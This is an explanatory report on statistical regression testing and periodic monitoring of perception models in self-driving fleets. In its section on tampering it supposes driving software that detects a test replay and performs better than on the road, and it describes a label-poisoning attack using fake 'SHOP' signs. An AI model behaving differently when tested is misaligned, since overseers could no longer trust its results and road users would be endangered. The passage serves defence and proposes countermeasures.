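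p = 2 · 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.03

The p-value is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the night slice counts as worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided version of the test that considers only splits in the harmful direction, which would give a p-value of 0.015. They also warn against comparing the two accuracies as if they came from different test cases. That mistake gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the night slice, and a tester would probably dismiss the drop.

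But the tester has probably looked at more than one slice. If there are 50 independent slices with 18 flips each, and the update has made none of them easier or harder, at least one will still give a p-value of 0.03 or lower about 79 per cent of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of slices, which lowers it to 0.001. The result for night stop signs is then no longer significant, because 18 flips would have to split 17 to 1 to meet that limit.

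This does not clear the update, because the correction reduces false alarms but lets more real losses through, and in a safety test a missed loss is usually the more serious error. The sensible response is to collect another 200 night stop signs and test them alone. Since the tester has chosen this slice in advance, the limit of 0.05 applies, and a second result of 14 to 4 would be statistically significant. The 14 failures already found are real whatever the p-value, which concerns only whether the model has got worse at night stop signs beyond these 200 pictures.

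Kübler and colleagues, who work on language models, also compared ways of combining results from many tasks into one verdict. Adding up all the flips works best when a loss affects many tasks. When performance drops on only one task, it is better to take the worst result and simulate how often chance alone would produce one as bad. In the sign example, adding up the flips would hide the loss in the night slice, because positive flips outnumber negative ones by 250 to 150.

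The number of flips is a poor guide to whether a model's average accuracy has fallen. In one of Kübler and colleagues' experiments, a compressed model's answers changed between right and wrong on 9.03 per cent of about 25,000 questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. Another compressed version changed on 8.71 per cent but showed no loss of accuracy. For a car, each negative flip can still matter even if average accuracy doesn't fall.

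McNemar's test counts only the cases where the two models disagree, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times with some randomness in its answers and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This nearly halved one test set and kept 86 per cent of the flips caused by one form of compression. Doing the same to a driving suite would be risky, because a clear daylight stop sign hardly ever flips, but a new model missing one would be among the worst things a test could reveal.

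There is no dependable way to predict which cases will flip, so running the whole suite remains the safer choice. Sheng and Lu tried signals such as a language model's confidence and the difference between the old and new outputs, and found none that worked best for every task and update. The negative flips were not simply the questions that were hardest for the old model. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that photographs whose results flipped tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many others.

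### How many cases a clean result needs

A model can pass every case in a slice and still have a dangerous failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n ≈ 3/p, which is known as the rule of three. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the tester needs about 47,000. A perfect score on the 200 night stop signs would rule out only failure rates above 1.5 per cent.

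Even a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a fleet that passes 200,000 stop signs a day would miss 20 every day.

The cases also have to be independent, and frames from the same video are not. At ten frames a second, 30,000 frames cover 50 minutes of driving, perhaps past a few dozen signs. Thirty frames of the same sign on the same approach are closer to one case than to thirty. The bound holds only for the mix of signs, weather and sensors in the test cases, so 30,000 dry-weather pictures are weak evidence of performance in snow.

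### From whole pictures to detected objects

A classifier gives one answer per picture, but a detector returns a list of boxes, so the tester first has to work out which box belongs to which labelled object. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a labelled sign is 40 pixels square and the detected box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the two share 1,200 of the 2,000 pixels they cover. The IoU is therefore 0.6, which passes a common minimum of 0.5.

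If several boxes could match several labels, software searches for the best overall pairing. Any label left without a box counts as a missed object, and leftover boxes count as false detections. For detectors, a negative flip is a labelled object that the old version found and the new one misses.

Small shifts in a box's position can cause such flips. If the box in the example is 15 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.45 and the tester records both a missed sign and a false detection, even though the detector found the sign. It helps to sort failures by type before drawing conclusions. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) distinguishes misses in which the detector moves a good box off the object, assigns the object the wrong class, or classifies it as background.

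Missed objects and false detections need separate counts, because missing a stop sign can make a car run it, while a false detection can make the car brake for nothing. Ghiani and colleagues counted the two kinds of error separately in malware detection. In one dataset, after updates without any protection against forgetting, 3.17 per cent of the malware went from caught to missed, while 0.48 per cent of harmless apps went from accepted to flagged. Nine-tenths of the apps were harmless, so a combined rate would have been only about 0.75 per cent.

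The usual summary score, mAP, can fail to show that an update has lost detections because it depends on the order of the detector's scores, not their size. If an update lowers every score by a tenth, mAP stays the same, but the car stops detecting signs that used to score just above its threshold. Testers should therefore count the objects that change between detected and missed at the threshold the car uses.

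Average precision also ignores time, as *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019) points out. Suppose a camera records a stop sign in 40 frames over four seconds. The old detector misses four scattered frames, and the new one misses four in a row. Both find the sign in 90 per cent of frames, but a car at 50 km/h travels more than five metres during the new detector's gap. A tester can detect the difference by also recording the longest gap for each object.

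Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, illustrate the danger with a stationary vehicle whose box shakes from frame to frame, so that the software wrongly predicts it will merge into traffic. They propose a Stability Index for each pair of consecutive frames:

SI = S_c · (S_l + S_e + S_h) / 3

S_c is 1 if the detector's confidence stays the same and falls as the confidence changes. The other three terms use IoU to compare the location, size and heading of the two boxes, after removing the object's own movement. With S_c = 0.7 and box terms of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.9, the index is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

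Wang and colleagues tested popular detectors on Waymo's public dataset and found no evident correlation between the index and mAP. Training one detector to make consistent predictions across frames raised its index for vehicles from 80.52 to 86.00 out of 100. The index measures only consistency, so a detector that makes the same error in every frame can still get a perfect score. The index must also be computed from the detector's raw output, because the tracking software that links boxes over time smooths out much of the flicker.

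Camera movement can inflate measures of flicker that compare the same pixel positions from frame to frame. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that, by this measure, an average of 30.25 per cent of pixels in drone video changed class between frames, compared with 26.24 per cent after correcting for the drone's movement. Comparing two versions of a model on the same recording avoids most of this problem.

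### Weighting flips by danger

So far every flip has counted equally, whether the model lost a stop sign or a parked car on the far side of a junction. A weighted balance gives each type of case i a weight wᵢ:

Balance = Σ wᵢ · (positive flips in i − negative flips in i)

In the worked example, the update has a net loss of 10 cases in the night slice and a net gain of 110 in the other 9,800 pictures. If all cases count equally, the update has a net gain of 100. If a stop sign missed at night counts more than 11 times as much as an ordinary case, the update does more harm than good. Few people would count a missed stop sign as much less than that.

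The risk formula R = Σ pᵢ · cᵢ · eᵢ suggests how to choose the weights. The test estimates pᵢ, the chance of failure. The weight of a single case is then the severity cᵢ times the exposure eᵢ, divided by the number of test cases of that type. The division matters because a good suite deliberately contains far more rare situations than the road does. (A missed sign does not always cause a crash, so the severity has to allow for that.)

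Severity estimates are rough, and a developer who chooses them after seeing the results can make almost any update look acceptable. It is better to set the severity weights before seeing the results and to report the unweighted counts as well. The most serious kind of error also varies with the object. Wang and colleagues note that an unsteady heading matters most for large vehicles, whereas for pedestrians an unsteady position or box size is worse.

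### Training methods that reduce negative flips

Developers can also train a new model to keep the old one's correct answers. Yan and colleagues adapted distillation from the old model for this purpose. Their version, focal distillation, applies a penalty to every training picture but makes it several times larger where the old model was right. The new model is then freer to depart from the old one's mistakes. They trained the same type of network twice on ImageNet and measured the flips from the first to the second:

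| Training method for the new model | Error rate (%) | NFR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No special measure | 30.29 | 6.44 |
| More weight on pictures the old model got right | 29.34 | 5.72 |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12 | 3.90 |
| Focal distillation | 30.47 | 2.35 |
| 16 networks averaged, in both versions | 25.98 | 1.70 |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips and barely changed the error rate. Averaging 16 networks did better, but it needs about 16 times the computation, which rules it out for most cars. When Yan and colleagues raised focal distillation's extra weight on correct answers from 5 to 20, the NFR rose to 6.94 per cent, higher than with no countermeasure. Focal distillation also helped much less when the update doubled the number of classes, reducing the NFR only from 8.05 to about 7 per cent.

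Ricci and colleagues designed margin-preserving training for updates that add classes. During training, they add a constant k to the score of every new class. The stop sign in the earlier example scores 4.0 for its own class and 3.6 for the new class of stop paddles. With k = 1.5, the paddle score rises to 5.1, so the training program counts the picture as an error and keeps widening the gap between the two scores. The car's software leaves out the constant, so the stop sign keeps its wider margin.

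The constant makes the new classes harder to recognise in use, so Ricci and colleagues also distil from the old model and an independent new one. On ImageNet, the constant alone reduced the NFR only to 7.7 per cent and raised the overall error rate from 32.9 to 34.1 per cent. Adding the distillation lowered the NFR to about 6 per cent and the overall error rate to 32.8 per cent. Distilling from eight new models and the old one gave a higher NFR, 7.6 per cent, despite using more models. The best value of k differed between datasets, so a developer would have to find it by trial.

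Ghiani and colleagues tested focal distillation over a long series of updates. They divided several years of Android apps into three-month periods and updated a malware detector after each one, mostly without all the earlier data. With one standard protection against forgetting, 3.40 per cent of the malware in one dataset went from caught to missed in an average update. Adding focal distillation reduced this to 1.19 per cent, about the same as with retraining on all the old data.

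On a second dataset, the same combination cut the malware NFR from 2.92 to 1.75 per cent, but the share of malware caught also fell, from 85.0 to 81.2 per cent. A developer who judged updates by NFR alone would still have preferred the new detector. Shipping the old model again would give an NFR of zero.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) notes that ordinary fine-tuning on old and new data together still leads to a high NFR, and proposes a method without distillation that interpolates between the old and new weights. None of these experiments used a driving detector, so their percentages are at best a rough guide to the gains for a car's perception system.

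### When the test harness is at fault

A test harness is the software that feeds cases to a model and scores its answers. An error in the harness can create false flips or hide real ones without a crash or warning. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found such an error in their own harness while testing V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta that learns to predict how a scene will develop. Each of the 506 tests showed the model a physically possible video and an impossible one, such as an object passing through a solid barrier. The harness used the model's prediction errors to determine which video the model rated as more plausible, but it had mistakenly included empty padding values in the average error.

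Correcting the mistake in the harness raised accuracy only from 48.3 to 48.5 per cent, so either version would have passed a check of average accuracy. Yet 11 tests changed their result, even though the model's weights stayed the same. Of these, 8 went from right in every setting to wrong in every setting, or the reverse.

Huo and colleagues ran every test in four settings, which for V-JEPA 2 differed in how much of the video the model saw before it predicted. They recorded how many of the four answers were right and reported two-to-two ties separately. In a second experiment, they kept the videos the same but deliberately changed the harness to score only predictions based on exactly the set length of video, leaving out the earlier predictions that the official method includes. Accuracy rose from 48.5 to 51.1 per cent even though the number of tests with a correct majority fell from 228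 to 226, because accuracy excluded ties and there were more ties after the change. The change moved 214 tests to a different category, 114 of them for the worse. A comparison of majority answers alone would have missed 43 of those 114.

The method requires four times as much testing, and there is still little evidence for it. Huo and colleagues devised the comparison after seeing the two harness changes, both of which involved the same model. That model scored about 50 per cent, as random guessing would, so its answers may have been easier to change than those of a good sign detector.

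Results can change even when the model and the harness stay the same. Kübler and colleagues ran an identical language-model test twice, and 1.3 per cent of the scores changed. Different hardware or serving software raised the figure to as much as 2.8 per cent, because computers round numbers differently depending on the order of the calculations. A language model builds each answer word by word, so one rounding difference can alter everything that follows. A detector processes each frame in a single pass and should be less sensitive, but a road sign whose score is close to the threshold can still be detected in one run and missed in the next.

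A tester can measure the noise between runs by running the old model twice before comparing it with the new one. If two runs of the same model differ on 20 cases out of 10,000, then 15 negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) are weak evidence of a loss. After any change to the test harness, the tester has to rerun the old model on the new harness, because comparing the new model with the old one's stored results would mix the effects of the two changes.

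## Running a test suite at regular intervals in operation

Comparing an update with the previous version shows how the two differ on the day of the comparison. The cars then run the new version for weeks or months, while lenses get scratched, mechanics replace cameras and cities put up new signs. A periodic test can find different problems depending on what has changed since the last run, and these changes are also the best guide to how often to run it.

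### Who has proposed repeated testing

In an early European proposal, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues (2021) recommended assessing the security and robustness of AI models throughout their life, rather than only once during development, because their behaviour can change over time. They wrote it for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They also suggested checking the same situation before and after a software update to see whether the new software can reach a decision faster. A tester who also compared the decisions themselves would find performance regressions.

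In Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT drew up 50 audit requirements for AI in vehicles. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, say that the list covers performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation over the whole life of a system. They present three requirements in detail:

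- Performance must stay within an allowed worst-case error.
- The training, test and evaluation datasets must be independent of each other.
- The developer must explain the model's decisions, so that an auditor can compare the model with its intended design.

An auditor could apply all three again after an update, but none of them includes guidance on when to do so. BSI released the final results as *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) and describes them in *Automated driving as an AI application area* as a first step towards a Technical Guideline. The trade site B2B Cyber Security reports that a follow-up project was to produce concrete test criteria. According to *A5* (2026), a notice from the security consultancy usd, BSI has since published a draft audit framework for AI systems in general, which was open for comment until the end of August 2026.

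Other proposals are more specific about what should trigger a test. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) calls for regression testing and renewed verification at field updates, along with revisions to the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Outside the car industry, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen test suite that runs automatically whenever the model version, the instructions given to the model or the underlying documents change. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to check that a developer's policy sets an audit frequency, which the developer chooses, and lists the changes that trigger an extra audit. Few proposals seem to name an interval in weeks or months, so a developer has to work one out from what each run can reveal.

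### What a second run can find

A perception model with frozen weights produces the same object list every time the same computer carries out the same operations in the same order on the same stored frames. Repeating the test therefore adds no evidence about the model itself. Running a slice of 200 nighttime stop signs every week for a year yields 10,400 results but still only 200 independent cases.

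A developer has to take precautions to get identical results. Computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but it gives 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. A processor that splits a sum among thousands of units may combine the parts in a different order each time, unless the developer fixes the order. Compression to whole numbers largely avoids this, because whole-number sums are the same in any order. A perception system that merges data over time also has to start each replay from the same internal state and receive the frames with the same timing. If a busy processor drops a frame, the object list can change.

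Once the developer controls these sources of variation, a changed result suggests that something other than the approved model has changed. A memory chip may have failed, a technician may have loaded the wrong settings, or an overheated processor may be skipping frames. Periodically replaying the suite on a frozen model therefore mainly tests hardware and configuration.

Replaying old frames cannot detect drift either. A perception system that misreads new LED speed-limit panels will keep passing a suite that contains only printed signs until the tester adds pictures of the panels.

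A model that adapts on the vehicle needs a full retest because its weights have changed since it passed. In *AdaptAV*, a large model in the cloud flags errors made by the small model in the car. The system then retrains the small model, sends it back to the car and repeats the process. Each round can remove an ability that the previous round preserved, so the model can give new results even on the same test frames. Suppose each of 10,000 cars received its own new weights every day, and one full run of the suite took a machine 28 hours. Testing every car's model would occupy more than 11,000 machines around the clock. The developer would have to shorten the suite, limit how far the weights can move, or let many cars share one adapted model.

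### When to run the test

Each trigger calls for a different test, because each changes a different part of the system:

| Trigger | What may have changed | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Weights, thresholds, supporting code | Full suite on the old and new versions |
| New city | Signs, road layouts, climate | Labelled pictures from that city |
| New season | Snow, low sun, leaves in front of signs | Fresh labelled pictures from the first weeks |
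| Sensor replacement | Alignment, focus, colour | Live pictures of known objects, taken by that car |
| Calendar date | Worn sensors, faulty memory, wrong settings | Short replay and live pictures in every car |

A test on stored snow images should run whenever the model is updated. A frozen model that passes the test in July will pass it again in December, so there is no reason to wait for winter. The first snowfall is a reason to collect new images.

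The calendar interval matters most for faults that arise in individual cars. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars passes 200,000 stop signs a day, and one car a day develops a fault that the test would reveal. If the test runs every 30 days, a faulty car drives for 15 days on average before its next test and passes 3,000 stop signs in that time. About 15 faulty cars are on the road at any moment. With a nightly test, the averages for a faulty car fall to half a day and 100 signs.

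Some faults come and go, such as a loose connector that fails only when it is warm. If tests are T days apart and each has an independent chance d of catching the fault, the average delay D before detection is

D = T · (1/d − 1/2)

If the suite runs every 30 days (T = 30) and each run has a 50% chance of detection (d = 0.5), the average delay is 45 days. Nightly testing cuts the delay to a day and a half. The formula does not apply to an original weakness that the suite leaves out, because the chance of detection is then zero on every run. Shortening the interval does not help in that case.

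Robotaxis return to a depot for charging and cleaning, so a nightly test adds little downtime. Private cars are harder to schedule. A developer could check the software's identity each time the car starts and run a longer replay while it charges.

### A parked car or the developer's servers

One run on the developer's servers covers the model in every car that has the same weights, provided the servers use the same build, which includes the compressed weights, the code that prepares the images and the underlying software libraries. Such details can affect a model's error. Ul Haq and colleagues tested two published steering networks on images for which error figures already existed. The Chauffeur network had a typical error (root mean square) of 2.3 degrees, compared with the published 1.45 degrees, and the Komanda network's error was about a fifth higher than published. The team had tried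 to follow the published settings and suspected that different versions of Python and its libraries caused the gap.

A parked car can test its own processor, memory and settings, which a data centre cannot do. The car needs no labels or copy of the previous model, because the servers compute the expected object list in advance and the car only checks that its own list matches, either exactly or within a small tolerance. A mismatch shows that the car differs from the approved build. Both lists could still be wrong when they match, so the developer relies on the labelled run in the data centre to check that the object list is correct.

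Replay feeds stored data into the software behind the sensors, so a car would still pass with a smeared lens or a camera that a minor collision has knocked two degrees out of line. Such a camera would place a sign 20 metres away about 70 centimetres from its true position. A depot can test for both faults by putting up a few signs at measured distances and comparing each car's live object list with the known layout. The test takes a minute or two and is especially useful after a mechanic has replaced a sensor.

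### One test from replay to signed record

Suppose a developer sends version 12 to the fleet and runs the full suite that night. The test harness first checks that it is testing the right software. It computes separate hashes of the weights, the suite and its own code, and compares each with the value approved at release. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the number.

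The harness then replays the stored camera frames together with the lidar and radar data from the same moments. It also needs the calibration values of the car that made the recording, which specify where each sensor pointed. Version 12 produces an object list for every frame. The harness scores each list against the labels and compares each case's result with version 11's.

The audit procedure of Alagarswamy and colleagues is a useful model for reaching a verdict. The auditor chooses and justifies a pass mark and describes the test before deciding between pass and fail. The team tried this on a network they had trained to classify 43 types of German traffic sign. To pass, the network had to identify more than 90 per cent of signs correctly in 2,580 clear pictures to which software had added heavy rain. It scored about 79 per cent and failed. It scored about 21 per cent when the team instead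 altered the pictures to mislead it. They stress that the 90 per cent mark was only an example, and that experts would have to judge whether the artificial rain was realistic.

A periodic test needs a limit on how far accuracy may fall from the previous version, as well as a fixed pass mark. A network whose accuracy drops from 99 to 91 per cent after an update still passes a 90 per cent mark, although it makes nine times as many errors. The developer needs to set a separate limit for each important slice of the test data and allow for chance variation.

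Some runs end without a usable result. If a server fails after 9,700 of 10,000 cases, the system has not passed, even if every answer so far was correct, because the missing 300 cases may include every stop sign at night. When Huo and colleagues tested video models, they counted failed runs separately and never as passes. Their software also did not allow results from different versions of the system to be combined.

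The record must contain enough information for someone else to repeat the test. Huo and colleagues stored the raw scores with the model version, settings, source files and hashes. New records could be added but could not replace old ones. For a car, the record should also contain the sensor serial numbers, the time and the result of every case. The tester then signs it with a private cryptographic key, so that anyone with the matching public key can detect later changes. If a signed record shows a failure, the developer responds, which may mean anything from examining a few images more closely to returning to version 11.

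### What stored frames leave out

Stored frames do not react to the car's decisions, which limits what any replay can find. The steering study by Ul Haq and colleagues gives an idea of how much this matters. They generated 90 scenarios that covered every pair of values for 32 features, such as weather, road shape and speed. In the offline test, a network passed if its average steering error on prepared images was below 2.5 degrees. In the online test, it passed if the simulated car it steered stayed within about a metre of the lane centre:

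| Network | Passed offline | Of these, failed online | Failed offline | Of these, failed online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

Across all three networks, 150 of the 194 tests that passed offline failed online. Of the 76 that failed offline, 74 also failed online. The other two were close to the limit, and the car stayed within it only because the road was short.

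In one scenario, the steering error was below one degree in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. This can happen because a car pointing one degree off course at 30 km/h moves 1.5 metres sideways in about ten seconds.

For a perception system, the equivalent online test connects the object list to the planner in a simulator. It shows whether the car brakes late when a sign disappears from the list for half a second. The developer should run this test with every update. Repeating it weekly adds little if the model, the simulator and the scenarios have not changed.

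Tests on simulated images can also give misleading results. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with similar stretches of real video. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in more than 95 per cent of the pairs. For Chauffeur, this was true of only 66 per cent, and in all the other pairs the error was larger on the simulated images. Developers should therefore check a failure in simulation against real images before blaming the update.

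### Automatic retraining and testing

Developers can connect testing to training so that every new model is tested. In ordinary software, continuous integration means that a server builds and tests the program whenever a programmer submits a change. *Continuous Integration of Neural Networks in Autonomous Systems* (Steffen, Zohren and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a driverless racing car built by students in Dortmund. The car drives between coloured cones. Lidar locates each object, the software cuts the matching patch from the camera image, and a small network identifies the cone's colour or rejects the patch as background.

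The team added pictures after every test drive, so the dataset changed about once a week. Retraining started automatically whenever the team added pictures, introduced a new way of altering existing ones, or changed the network design or training method. The server then tested the retrained network on pictures the team had recorded with the car's own sensors. If the retrained network performed better than the previous one, it became the version used in the car's software.

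Over many rounds, accuracy on the team's own test pictures rose from 18.37 to 91.83 per cent. The gain came mainly from changes in how the software prepared the pictures and processed the results, but the automation encouraged the students to try dozens of versions. It also saved waiting time because nobody had to start each step by hand. A new network was sometimes ready in 8 hours instead of 48, although the computation took just as long.

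The rule for accepting a new network is based only on the overall result, which can hide lost abilities, so it suits a racing team better than a robotaxi company. Steffen and colleagues recognise a related problem. Two networks with the same error rate can steer the car very differently if one gets every blue cone right and every yellow one wrong while the other's mistakes are spread evenly. They propose running the later stages of the driving software as part of the test. A road vehicle's pipeline would also need to block any update that loses too many cases in a safety-critical slice, and a person should approve the release.

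Running the full test suite after every small change would slow development. Huo and colleagues suggest running a short suite after each change to the software that runs the model, and the full suite for scheduled releases. A short suite for road signs might contain clear examples of every important sign, plus cases that earlier versions stopped getting right. If the short suite fails, the developer knows within minutes, but a pass does not replace the full run.

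### Storage and computing time

A full perception suite is large but manageable. For example, 10,000 ten-second clips at ten frames a second contain a million frames. Uncompressed, these need about 6.2 terabytes for one camera at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about 50 terabytes for eight. Ordinary video compression would save most of this space, but it blurs fine detail and could change the test result for a small, distant sign. Replaying the clips at normal speed takes about 28 hours on one machine, or 17 minutes on 100.

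A parked car can run only a much smaller test suite. Two hundred clips from one camera take up 124 gigabytes uncompressed and take 33 minutes to replay. A depot can load that much by cable, but sending it wirelessly to every private car would be slow and expensive. Since the replay in the car only checks the hardware and settings, a few dozen well-chosen clips should usually be enough.

Driving simulations take more time per case. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20 or 30 minutes for each scenario on a desktop computer. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from General Motors, reports 224 simulated tests of lane keeping and cruise control in seven types of vehicle. The tests took 59 hours. The number of software combinations can also grow quickly, because owners may decline an update. If owners can accept or decline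 each of ten updates, there are 1,024 possible combinations.

To save time after an update, Bombarda and colleagues first ran the tests that had come closest to failing before it. Cruise control, for example, had to keep at least 20 metres from the car in front, so a test with a smallest gap of 21 metres came before one with a gap of 40. Where several vehicle types behaved alike, they tested only one. Over five updates, this saved up to about 3.3 hours on average and found 78.8 per cent of the failing tests. It worked best when an update was small and left the tests in largely the same order of closeness to failure.

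Missing a fifth of the failures is a serious drawback of running fewer tests. Spreading all 224 tests over 20 machines would cut the time from 59 hours to about three. The ranking is still useful for deciding which tests to run first, because finding a failure early can stop a bad release sooner. However, these tests concerned vehicle control, and a detector's margins may be less useful for ranking tests.

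### When the model has already met the test

A test suite measures how well a model recognizes new pictures only if neither those pictures nor near copies of them were used in training. The independence requirement in the German audit list addresses this, and Alagarswamy and colleagues checked it by examining the records and code for the data split. They warn against putting pictures from one recorded scene in both the training and test sets. This mistake is easy to make with fleet data, because a robotaxi may pass the same stop sign, half covered by the same branch, every day for a month. If Tuesday's picture goes into training and Wednesday's into the suite, the model can pass because it has memorized the place. Reserving whole junctions or districts for testing prevents this.

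Test data can also influence a model that never trains on it, because the developer makes choices based on the results. Suppose 20 candidate models would each get 95 per cent of signs right in the long run. Tested on 1,000 pictures, each will score a little above or below that by chance. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 96.3 per cent on average, and a developer who picks it will expect an improvement that does not exist. Real candidates make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect, but the scores from a suite that guides every decision for years will still come to overstate performance.

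The remedy is to keep an open suite and a sealed one. Engineers can run the open suite as often as they like and study every failure. A separate team keeps the sealed suite, runs it only for release approvals and periodic tests, and reports the verdict and the scores for each slice. When a failure in the sealed suite is important enough for the engineers to see the images, the team moves those cases to the open suite and replaces them with new ones. Otherwise, the engineers may train on the 14 failed stop signs until the model recognises those signs but few others.

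### Tampering with the suite

Someone can make a bad model pass by deleting a few hard cases from the test suite, lowering a threshold or editing a label. An employee under pressure to meet a release date has as much opportunity to do this as an outside attacker. Comparing hashes of the suite and the pass marks with approved hashes reveals such changes, as long as the people who train the model cannot also replace the approved hashes. A second person should have to approve every deletion.

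Dede and colleagues describe an attack in which someone puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Cars stop and report an unusual situation, and a human reviewer marks the sign as one to ignore. After enough reports, the next update teaches cars to ignore such signs. The attacker then uses a sticker to turn the T on real stop signs into an H, and updated cars drive through without stopping. Test cases taken from the same reports would have the same wrong label, so the suite also needs independently labelled pictures of real stop signs with stickers and other damage.

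In another of their scenarios, an attacker breaks into the manufacturer's servers and sends the fleet a model that fails to recognise pedestrians. The cars accept it because it comes from the usual server. Periodically replaying the test suite in the car could reveal the switch, unless the attacker can also change the expected answers on that server. The developer should store the expected answers and the signing key on a separate system. Dede and colleagues also recommend checking the authenticity of software before installation, protecting the logs and giving each employee only the access they need.

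The software can also detect that it is being tested and perform better than it does on the road. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced their pollution only during those tests. Driving software could in principle detect a replay similarly, for instance from a clock that does not match the date of the recording, and switch to a slower, more accurate model. An outside tester can guard against this by taking the software from a randomly chosen car, checking its hash, and running cases the developer has never seen.

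## Finding errors on live road data without labels

A stored test suite covers only the situations that people have added to it. The fleet meets many others, but its recordings arrive without labels, and there are too many for people to label. A thousand cars with one camera each, recording ten frames a second for ten hours a day, produce 360 million frames a day. Developers therefore need, in place of labels, a signal that software can compute automatically and that tends to change when the perception system makes mistakes.

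The detector's own confidence is the easiest error signal to obtain without labels, but it works badly. Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits turned by up to 90 degrees. Its performance fell by more than 90 per cent, while its confidence fell by only 14 per cent. A detector may also produce no box, and so no confidence score, for a sign it misses completely. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, used a low maximum confidence score to flag lidar frames with a missed object and did worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which raises the maximum score.

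### A second network that predicts errors

In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub trained a small second network to detect when an object detector performs badly. They ran a trained detector on labelled images it had not trained on, computed its mean average precision (mAP) for each frame, and marked the lowest-scoring frames as failures. The second network learned to recognise these frames from the mean, maximum and spread of each channel in the detector's last convolutional layer. It outputs the probability that a frame is a failure, and it needs no labels after training.

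Researchers usually score such monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The table also includes two newer monitors from 2026. KITTI, BDD and nuScenes are public collections of driving data:

| Monitor | Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | KITTI | KITTI | 0.85–0.90 |
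| Rahman and colleagues | BDD | BDD | 0.80–0.82 |
| Rahman and colleagues | KITTI | BDD | 0.83–0.86 |
| Rahman and colleagues | BDD | KITTI | 0.59–0.70 |
| Layer Feature Attention (LFA) | KITTI | KITTI | 0.84–0.91 |
| Layer Feature Attention (LFA) | BDD | BDD | 0.72–0.80 |
| TRIM | nuScenes | nuScenes | 0.70 |

The monitors use different detectors and definitions of a bad frame, so small differences between their scores mean little. The drop in AUROC to 0.59 is more serious, because it happened when both the detector and its monitor moved to unfamiliar data. At the alarm setting Rahman and colleagues chose, the monitor flagged 81 per cent of the bad frames in that test, but with such a low AUROC it must also have flagged many good ones. On familiar data it caught only 52 to 66 per cent of the bad frames.

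A frame's mAP can also be high when the detector misses a single pedestrian among many well-detected cars. Keser and Knoll (2026) therefore trained the monitor in *LFA* to predict whether the detector had missed any object. The monitor combines signals from four layers of the detector, and it had a higher AUROC than three older methods in every comparison. However, how many errors it caught still depended on the alarm threshold. With one detector on KITTI, it overlooked 21 per cent of the frames with missed objects, while a simpler monitor that used only the last layer overlooked 6 per cent. Some of its apparent false alarms came from frames in which annotators had left distant vehicles or a bicycle unlabelled, so missing labels can make a monitor seem less accurate than it is.

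TRIM predicts whether a lidar detector is missing a road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. It uses a summary of the detector's internal signals over four frames, which span 1.5 seconds. Adding this short history raised AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. Predictions for half a second ahead were about as good as those for the current frame, although this may be partly because some misses lasted that long.

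None of these definitions depends on whether the car needed to react to the missed object. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an argument that monitors should detect errors that affect the planner rather than prediction errors in general. A missed cyclist in the car's lane would then count, but a missed van behind a fence might not.

### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means

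A monitor that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of good frames can still give mostly false alarms if dangerous errors are rare. At ten frames a second, it checks 36,000 frames an hour and gives about 360 false alarms, or one every ten seconds. If the detector makes a dangerous error in one frame in 10,000, there are 3.6 such frames an hour. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of them gives about three correct alarms an hour, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are correct.

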